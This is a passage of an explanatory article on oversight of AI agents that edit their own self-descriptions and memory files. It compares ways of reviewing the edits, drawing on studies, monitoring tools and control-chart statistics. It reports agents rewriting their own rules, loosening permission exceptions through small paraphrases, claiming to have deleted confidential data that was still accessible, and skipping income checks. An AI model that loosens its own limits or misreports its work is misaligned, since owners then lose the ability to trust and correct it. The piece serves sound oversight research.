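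Merging paraphrases can also hide a loosened rule. The software treats two lines as the same boundary if they share at least 80% of their distinct words and are similar enough in sequence. For example, an agent might start with revision 1 of the permission rule, which makes an exception if the user "has already approved the action", and end with revision 2, which changes "the action" to "a similar action". The two lines share 12 of 14 distinct words, or 86%, and would probably pass the sequence test too. The software would then treat the wider exception as a rewording.

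Ng and colleagues are cautious about their results. They measured changes in what agents wrote about themselves, but did not test whether behaviour changed to match. Showing an agent both profiles may suggest to the agent that it ought to have changed. Ruthless characters may add kinder rules because developers trained the underlying model to be helpful and harmless. To check this, the researchers would need to run a comparison without characters, which they have not yet done. Most pilot agents also died early, which left them little chance to revise. In the three runs with a breakdown, only 3 of 75 survived to the end.

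### The story of Hazel

An anecdote from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is closer to the drift that worries reviewers. Live in the Future's *One AI Agent Rewrote Its Own Personality 12 Times in a Month* recounts a post by an agent called Hazel, which reported finding a rule in its SOUL.md that it did not remember writing. Hazel began each session by computing a hash of its configuration files, a short code that changes if their contents do. Over 30 days, it counted 14 edits, two by its owner and 12 of its own.

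As the article acknowledges, this is one agent's report about itself, and no one has independently validated its method. A language model can write a convincing account of something that never happened. A hash also shows only that a file has changed, so Hazel would have needed other records to work out who made each edit.

Even if the count is right, it doesn't establish that anything went wrong. The article calls the edits unauthorized, but OpenClaw's starter text for SOUL.md invites the agent to develop the file, as long as it tells the user. The article also combines Hazel's 12 edits with results from unrelated research to argue that drift accelerates. It then concedes that the figures can't be combined without untested assumptions. The count doesn't show whether the edits became more frequent or all went in the same direction. At most, the story gives an owner reason to check how often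 her own agent edits its file.

### Putting the original self-description back

An owner who finds that her agent's self-description has drifted can restore the original. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested whether doing so also returns the agent's behaviour to normal. Tallam suspected it might not, because the agent would still have memories from when the edited version was in use.

The model, GPT-4.1 mini, began with a self-description with instructions to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty. It answered five workplace questions that had no clear right answer, such as whether to approve a contract with one vague clause when colleagues were pressing to sign. Tallam then replaced the self-description with one containing instructions to be concise and decisive and to minimize caveats, and tested the model again.

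Next, while the edited self-description was in place, a user repeatedly asked for fast, confident answers, and the agent decided which of these exchanges to store in its memory. Tallam then restored the original self-description but kept the memory. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 1 to 7.

| What the judge scored | Original text, no memory | Edited text, no memory | Edited text, with memory | Original restored, memory kept | Share of the shift that remained |
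|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, decisive style | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 0.68 |
| Preference for immediate action | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 0.65 |
| Thoroughness | 7.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 0.94 |
| Openness about uncertainty | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 0.94 |
| Match with the current self-description | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 3.6 | – |

The last column compares the restored agent with the edited agent that had a memory. For style, the restored agent was still 3.4 points above the original score, and the edited agent had been 5 points above it:

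(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

Tallam calculates this share only for style, but the same formula gives the other values in the column. About two thirds of the change in style remained after the restoration, as did almost all of the loss in thoroughness. A reviewer who checked only the self-description would have found the original wording, although the agent no longer behaved as that wording described.

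The experiment was small, with one model family, five questions and a model as the only judge. The style scores may also exaggerate the share that remained, because both edited versions scored 7.0, the top of the scale, and the real shift could have been larger.

The content of the memory is a bigger problem. The user had told the agent to remember that the team valued speed over completeness, and had asked for "the most likely answer and a next action". An agent with the careful self-description and these notes may have been following the user's requests. To test this, Tallam would have needed an agent that kept the original self-description throughout and had the same conversations. If that agent had also scored about 5.4, the requests would explain the result, and the temporary edit would have made no lasting difference.

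On 18 April 2026, Tallam ran another test, giving ten tasks to GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Software, rather than a judge, measured how far each answer was from the one the same model gave under the original self-description. For GPT-4o mini, the restored agents' answers were on average 78% as far from the original answers in meaning as those of edited agents with a memory. For Claude, the figure was 80%. This appears to confirm the earlier result with models from two companies.

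But the memory in this test was a fixed set of 50 short technical questions and answers, written in advance and unrelated to the tasks. Going by this description, a restored agent received the same text as it would have if nobody had edited its self-description. The test therefore shows that 50 irrelevant notes can change a model's answers, but it can't show that the edit had a lasting effect. Tallam draws a milder conclusion, that the test can't separate the influence of memory from the effect of any change to the model's input.

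The length of the answers supports this reading. GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters under the original self-description, but 575 after Tallam restored it and left the notes in place. The notes were brief, and the model may have copied their style. The distances also ignore direction, so an answer can be as far from the original as an edited agent's answer is without resembling the edited agent's answer.

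Tallam plans a larger study of 2,700 answers, in which some agents will receive filler text of the same length instead of the notes. This could show whether the notes matter more than any other added text. But none of the study's six conditions includes an agent that builds up a memory from the same conversations while its self-description stays unedited.

The concern is still reasonable, because a line in MEMORY.md that permits routine emails can weaken a restored rule about asking permission. An owner who restores a rule should also search the notes for exceptions to it.

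### Checking what an agent did

Even a complete set of files contains only what someone wrote down, and an agent's account of its work can be wrong. Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which an agent reported finishing a task it had not finished. In one, the agent claimed to have deleted confidential information that was still accessible. If an agent records a claim like this in its notes, a reviewer needs outside evidence to catch the mistake.

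*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, examines how people look for such evidence. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where researchers test agents on ordinary scientific tasks. Passi also co-wrote the position paper that argued that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them, so the two works are not independent.

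One task used videos of fruit flies near a small light. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and off, then average the results across the flies. Its final figures were close enough to the right answer to pass, and the researchers at first thought it had succeeded. When they reviewed its steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly's speeds happened to be close to the group average.

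The researchers caught this mistake by checking the agent's work step by step, which can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite another study, in which five agents worked together to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. Reading them would take about half an hour, perhaps longer than finding the answer without the agents.

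Passi and Singh warn that agents' explanations of their actions are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect, though asking for them would be quicker. The lead researcher used a better shortcut in a task about walking flies. A fly's left and right legs alternate, so he plotted the positions of two leg tips and checked that the lines rose and fell in opposite phase. If they didn't, something had already gone wrong. An owner could likewise compare the emails her agent sent with the approvals she gave, to test the permission rule without reading every log.

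A quick check only catches the errors it tests for. The lead researcher described another mistake, in which an agent moves data between two programming languages that number video frames differently. Every label is then off by one frame, but the plot still looks plausible.

Some changes are visible only across many runs. Live in the Future recounts a consultant's article in the magazine *CIO* about an agent that helped with lending decisions. People adjusted its prompts, added a tool and upgraded its model. Eventually it skipped the income check in 20–30% of cases, although no single run looked obviously wrong. The account is second-hand and does not identify the lender. If it is accurate, a reviewer checking one application at a time could easily have mistaken each skipped check for an isolated lapse.

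The fieldwork supports checking actions as well as text, but it gives no estimate of how often people miss errors. The people Passi and Singh observed were specialists testing agents on purpose. An owner with other work to do would probably look less closely.

### The case for readable memory

Text files are still much easier to review than a model's weights, which some systems can also adjust during use. Engineers can save, compare and restore weights too, but a comparison would show only changed numbers, which nobody could read as a rule about asking permission. When someone took over Ash's memory, the new name appeared there in plain words.

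Tallam proposes a rough score for how hard each part of an agent is to oversee:

*g* = *μc*(1 − *r*) / (*o* + 0.05)

Here *μ* is how often the part changes, *c* is how strongly it affects the rest of the agent, *r* is how easily people can reverse a change, and *o* is how easily they can observe it. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the 0.05 keeps the score finite when *o* is close to zero.

| Part of the agent | How often it changes (*μ*) | Effect on the rest (*c*) | Ease of reversal (*r*) | Ease of observation (*o*) | Score (*g*) |
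|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Weights that change during use | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

The self-description scores lowest, although it changes most often, because people can easily read and restore it. Memory scores much higher; a reviewer can read a stored note but may not know how much weight the agent will give it. Tallam chose these values as illustrations and did not measure them. The self-description's high reversibility value applies only to its text, since behaviour may be harder to restore if the notes have also changed.

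Readable records also let other people check a claim. Bau Lab's *Suggestions* lists proposed corrections to *Agents of Chaos* that came from comparing the paper with saved chats and session logs. Each correction cites its evidence, and co-authors and outside reviewers can dispute any of them. An agent's owner could likewise use saved conversations to check a preference that the agent's notes attribute to them.

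This advantage depends on people using the records, and these studies did not test how well people use them. Bau Lab counted edits, Ng and colleagues compared profiles with software and some hand coding, and Tallam relied on a model and on measures of distance. Passi and Singh observed people, but only as they examined individual runs. None asked reviewers to read an agent's files over several weeks and report what had changed. The edits from Ash, Doug and Mira could provide realistic material for such a test.

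## A worked example: comparing with the last version or with the first

Nobody has yet asked reviewers to follow a drifting file for weeks, but a simple calculation can show how much their choice of earlier version for comparison matters. Suppose an agent revises its self-description 20 times, and each revision makes it slightly more willing to act without asking. A reviewer rates this willingness numerically in each version she reads. Her ratings vary at random around the true value with a standard deviation of σ, so about two thirds of them fall within σ of it. Each revision raises the true value by 0.3σ. She flags a problem if she rates the current version more than 3σ above the earlier one.

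### Twenty small differences or one large one

To compare two versions, she has to rate both, and each rating has some error. The variances of independent errors add, so the difference between the ratings has a variance of 2σ² and a standard deviation of √2 × σ, or about 1.41σ.

In a last-version comparison, the true difference is 0.3σ. She flags it only if error adds another 2.7σ, which is 1.91 standard deviations (2.7/1.41). If the errors follow a normal distribution, this happens 2.8% of the time. With no drift at all, error would have to supply the whole 3σ, or 2.12 standard deviations, which happens 1.7% of the time. If the 20 reviews are independent, the chance that she flags at least one of them is:

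- with drift: 1 − (1 − 0.028)²⁰ ≈ 43%
- without drift: 1 − (1 − 0.017)²⁰ ≈ 29%

A flag is therefore weak evidence of drift. If half of all agents drifted like this one, a flag at some point in the 20 reviews would raise the probability from 50% to only 60%.

If she compares the twentieth revision with the original once, she has to detect a difference of 6σ. She misses it only if error reduces it by at least 3σ, so she catches the drift 98% of the time. Her chance of a false alarm is 1.7%, because she makes only one comparison.

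| Revision under review | Chance of a flag against the last version | Chance of a flag against the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 2.8% | 14% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 50% |
| 15 | 2.8% | 86% |
| 20 | 2.8% | 98% |

A reviewer who has only compared successive versions might try to estimate the total drift by adding up her 20 judgements. The sum would average 6σ, the true drift, but its error would grow to √20 × √2σ, or about 6.3σ, which is larger than the drift. If she set her limit high enough to keep false alarms at 1.7%, she would detect the drift only 12% of the time. The error grows because she rates both texts afresh at every review. If she wrote down one rating for each version and reused it, the ratings in the middle would cancel out, and the sum would be the last rating minus the first.

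### What the model leaves out

Random error is only part of the reviewer's problem. Even without it, she would never flag a step of 0.3σ, which is well below her 3σ limit, and would always flag the total change. The limit is reasonable for a single edit but lets through any number of small ones.

The model also assumes that she rates each text separately. With a diff, she may judge one small edit much more precisely than she could rate a whole file. If her error for each step were below about 0.32σ, adding up the 20 steps would be at least as accurate as comparing the first and last texts. But she would have to keep a running total, which few reviewers are likely to do.

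The model doesn't include errors that repeat. A reviewer who misreads the permission rule in the same way every time may see no difference between any two versions. The model also leaves out forgetting, tiredness, and the possibility that she notices the drift and accepts it. A change that matters only in doubtful cases, such as "unless" becoming "if", is hard to place on a numerical scale.

Finally, every step in the model has the same size and direction. The simulated agents that revised their profiles mostly added boundaries, and the models that rewrote documents did most of their damage in a few large errors. If the whole 6σ change came in one revision, comparing with the last version at the next review would catch it 98% of the time. A reviewer who compares only with the original every few months would find it later.

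### Control charts in manufacturing

Factories face a similar problem when a machine slips slightly out of adjustment. Engineers plot measurements of the product on a control chart to detect changes in the process. A Shewhart chart, the basic kind, signals a possible change when a single measurement lies more than three standard deviations from the target. Because each measurement is tested alone, a long run of slightly high ones may never trigger a signal.

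A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, carries small deviations forward. If *yᵢ* is the distance of the latest measurement above the target, in standard deviations, the running sum is:

*Cᵢ* = max(0, *Cᵢ*₋₁ + *yᵢ* − *k*)

The allowance *k* keeps ordinary variation from adding up, and the chart signals when the sum passes a limit, *h*. A second sum tracks deviations below the target. In the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) recommends setting *k* to half the shift the engineer wants to catch. No other chart with the same rate of false alarms catches a shift of that size sooner on average.

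The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example in which measurements should average 50, with a standard deviation of 5. After the seventh measurement, the average rises to about 56.5. None of the next eight measurements crosses the Shewhart limit of 65, but the cumulative sum passes its own limit at the fifth of them.

The table shows the average number of measurements before a signal, for a CUSUM with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5. The row for 0.25 comes from *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a post on the blog of the software maker JMP. The other rows come from the textbook chapter.

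| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart chart | CUSUM chart |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects shifts of 0.5 or 1 standard deviation about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, and it gives fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for large shifts, so engineers often use both.

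These delays assume that the process shifts suddenly and stays there. Gradual drift needs a separate calculation, which *Statistical Process Control* (Knoth, 2024) provides as part of a software package. For the agent with 20 revisions, the CUSUM's advantage would be smaller, because a drift of 0.3σ per revision soon becomes large enough for either chart to detect. If the reviewer knew the original's true value and made no random errors, her ratings would reach the Shewhart limit at the tenth revision, and the cumulative sum would pass its limit at the seventh.

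Both charts measure from a fixed target, so even the Shewhart chart is better than a last-version comparison, which would take about 36 reviews on average to produce a flag. However, an error in the target can make both charts inaccurate. If the reviewer had rated the original 0.5σ too low, a cumulative sum would include that error as a shift in every later version. She could reduce this error by rating the original several times before the agent starts work and using the average.

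To check a repair, engineers also restart the sum halfway to its limit. This cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 measurements to 6.35, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 measurements to 430. An owner could similarly watch an agent more closely after she restores an old rule, since restoring the text may not return the agent's behaviour to normal.

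### Approved edits and the moving baseline

The main objection to comparing with the original is that owners have good reasons to change their agents' instructions. After a year of approved edits, a diff against the first version may mark nearly every line, and the reviewer could easily overlook one change that nobody approved. Making the approved text the new baseline would shorten the diff, but if she does this after every approval, she is again comparing with the last version, and the baseline moves with every small change she lets through.

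The worked example can show how large this drawback is. In the table, the reviewer compares the current version with her baseline just before she replaces the baseline.

| Baseline replaced after | Comparisons | Chance of at least one flag, with drift | Chance of at least one flag, without drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every revision | 20 | 43% | 29% |
| Every 5 revisions | 4 | 46% | 7% |
| Every 10 revisions | 2 | 75% | 3% |
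| All 20 revisions | 1 | 98% | 2% |

Replacing the baseline less often helps a lot, partly because it reduces false alarms. But no interval is safe in general, because slower drift could still go undetected.

A log of approved changes would let the reviewer keep comparing with the original without rechecking changes she has already allowed. Each entry could record the old and new wording, the date, who approved the change and why. Software could then apply the approved edits to the original and show only where the current file differs from the result. This should expose any edit that nobody approved, but it would hide drift made up entirely of approved edits. The owner in the invented example might have approved all five revisions of the permission rule. She would therefore also need to read all the entries for one rule together, because five exceptions are probably easier to recognize as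 a trend in one list than when spread over five months.

The log needs protection too, because an agent that can edit it could hide its changes. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a monitoring tool for programming agents that cryptographically links its log entries, so that later tampering can be detected. This protects the record of what someone approved, but the approvals could still have been mistakes.

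Another option is a short list of commitments that the agent cannot edit, such as "The agent asks before it emails anyone for the first time." The reviewer would check the current file against this list instead of against the whole original, so she wouldn't have to sort through approved changes of tone or layout. She would miss drift in anything the list leaves out, and she would still have to check the agent's notes for exceptions.

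The commitments should describe particular actions. Wang's tool compares what users type with sentences that describe good and bad practice. When these sentences were general maxims, such as "simplicity over cleverness", the tool did no better than chance at telling good requests from bad ones. It did much better with concrete sentences about checking a deployment or searching the notes. Wang attributes the improvement mainly to grammar, because the concrete sentences were closer in form to users' requests. The result is therefore weak evidence about human readers, but a person would also find it easier to tell whether an agent had emailed a stranger than whether it had been "respectful of boundaries".

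An owner will sometimes want to relax a commitment, so the list can drift just as the file did, but it is short enough for her to compare every new version with the first. Wang's tool has a related safeguard for its own sentences. Before accepting an update, it tests the old and new sets of sentences on the same examples and rejects the new set if performance falls by more than a small amount. It marks smaller losses as marginal. A user who accepted many marginal updates could still lose a lot of performance overall, unless each test also included the first set.

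A reader who has never seen the versions in between has not grown used to the changes. She should receive both the original and the current text, and write down what seems to have changed before she reads the log, so that the reasons for each approval don't persuade her too early. She will flag some changes that the owner made deliberately. Sorting these out takes time, but it gives the owner a chance to reconsider them.

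Adding a second reader without changing the comparison helps much less. In the worked example, two independent reviewers who each compare successive versions would flag the drift 68% of the time over 20 reviews, but they would also raise a false alarm in 50% of cases without drift. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that when people search pictures for hidden objects, a second searcher reduced the extra misses caused by rare targets in some studies but not in others.

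### Rare problems and planted ones

In the worked example the file gets worse at every revision, but most reviewers will probably read many files with nothing seriously wrong. This in itself makes reviewing harder. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed that people do badly at finding things that seldom appear, and raised the concern that this could affect searches for knives in luggage or tumours in mammograms. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that miss rates in such experiments have risen from 10% to 30–40% or more when researchers made the target rarer and changed nothing else.

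People are even more likely to miss extremely rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that in a game with 78 kinds of illegal item, players found 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the paper behind these figures, found that detection fell with the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered detection by roughly the same number of percentage points.

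When targets are rare, people demand stronger evidence before they report one, and they give up searching sooner. Caruso and colleagues attribute most of the change in performance to the stricter standard rather than to a weaker ability to tell targets from other objects. Some misses are hasty answers, which people can correct if they get a second chance.

A stricter standard would hurt last-version comparisons the most. If the reviewer raised her limit from 3σ to 4σ, her chance of flagging anything in 20 such comparisons would fall from 43% to about 9%. With a single comparison to the original, she would still catch the drift 92% of the time.

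Rarity may affect a reviewer of text less than these experiments suggest, because she seldom learns whether she was right. When people hear after each answer that there was again no target, they become reluctant to report one. Without feedback, the effect of rarity can shrink or disappear, and people who sort ambiguous items sometimes start to count more of them as targets (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021, *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*). Caruso and colleagues describe a road-hazard experiment in which drivers missed more hazards when hazards were rare, but only if they received feedback. A reviewer with no feedback might begin to flag harmless edits instead of missing bad ones. If the owner tells her each time that she raised another false alarm, she could start to miss more bad edits.

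Airport security measures its screeners with a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of weapons or explosives into X-ray images of real bags and notifies the screener straight away when one was planted. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to take extra training.

Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find the real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among shapes resembling an L, and only 10% of 250 pictures contained a T. The researchers then tried adding 50 pictures with feedback, either in one block in the middle, where half contained a T, or scattered throughout, where all did. With the added pictures, students found more of the rare targets and searched longer before reporting that there was no T, about 3.0 seconds compared with 2.8. False alarms stayed rare, although *Individual differences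 predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that earlier bursts of frequent targets had increased them.

In later experiments in the same paper, the benefit went mainly to targets resembling the planted ones, and seemed to come from making targets appear more common rather than from the feedback. If text works the same way, planting glaring edits such as "Post without asking" would mainly train a reviewer to find other glaring edits. To test her on drift, someone would have to loosen a rule a little at a time over several reviews, using a copy of the file that the agent never loads, because the test could otherwise change the agent's behaviour.

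Testing one person this way takes a long time. If a reviewer caught 14 of 20 planted cases, her true detection rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. Someone who reads one file a month would need years to complete even 20 cases, if each lasts several reviews. An organization could get results sooner by combining those of many reviewers, but the combined figure would not show which reviewers needed help.

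### Software that scores edits

A human reviewer may get bored, but software can check every edit. In *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026) present a method for scoring how an edit changes one trait, in this case an agent's tendency to seek sensitive data such as passwords. They tested it on skill files, which tell an agent how to carry out a type of task.

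A language model converts the old and new versions of a file into vectors. The software scales both vectors to the same length, subtracts the old from the new, and scales the difference to a standard length. This keeps the direction of the change in meaning but not its size. People or a language model label examples between −1 and +1, and a linear model learns from them which directions go with more data-seeking.

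The examples came from 63 public skill files. For each file, the researchers wrote a version that clearly increased or decreased data-seeking. They wrote both versions for five of the files, which made 68 pairs. They predicted each pair's label with a model trained on the other 67.

| Method | Direction of the change correct |
|---|---|
| Rules that look for suspicious phrases | 63.2% |
| The trained linear model | 91.2% |
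| GPT-5.4, asked about each edit | 100% |

The linear model got 6 of the 68 pairs wrong. Its wrong predictions were close to zero, and the true changes in those pairs were smaller than average. The method was therefore least reliable on small changes, the kind that make up drift.

A bigger gap is that every edit in the test deliberately changed the trait. Leshin and colleagues point out that most real edits are harmless, but the test included no neutral edits, so nobody knows how often the method would raise a false alarm. The rate for Ash, Doug and Mira is about 320 edits a month each, so false alarms on even 5% of edits would give an owner 16 alerts a month per agent.

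Leshin and colleagues intend the method to score only the updates since the previous check, and they suggest adding up the scores to estimate how far a skill has moved in total. The software gives the same answer every time for the same pair of texts, so it has none of the reviewer's random error. If it kept the length of each change, the steps would add up exactly to the difference between the first and last versions. But the scaling discards the length, so a tiny edit can count as much as a large one in the same direction, and any constant bias in the scores builds up with every edit. Scoring the current file directly against the first version would avoid this, although the researchers did not test the method on texts separated by many edits.

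Nautilus Compass instead looks for drift in the requests a user types to a programming agent. It compares each request with sentences describing good practice and known mistakes, averages the three closest matches of each kind, and subtracts one average from the other. If a request resembles the known mistakes, the tool adds a warning to what the agent reads.

On 100 invented requests, half good and half bad, the tool classified 84% correctly at its best setting. Its AUC was 0.92, meaning it ranked a random good request above a random bad one 92% of the time. But Wang had already added ten sentences based on the tool's mistakes on those same requests, and before that, accuracy was 77% and the AUC was 0.84. The abstract reports an AUC of 0.83 on separate requests from real sessions, but the evaluation section lists those results as still to come, so the 0.83 is hard to rely on.

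The warnings barely changed how the agents behaved. Wang gave 20 bad requests to six models with and without a warning, and a seventh model scored the replies from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.83 without the warning and 0.84 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Resistance to inventing past agreements improved from 0.80 to 0.87, but that was the only clear gain among four measures, and one such gain by chance would not be very surprising.

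Neither tool can yet replace a comparison with the original. GPT-5.4's perfect score suggests a simpler use of software, in which a language model compares the first and current wording of each important rule and the reviewer reads both whenever the model reports a difference. But the edits in that test were clear, and a model might still miss a change from "unless" to "if".
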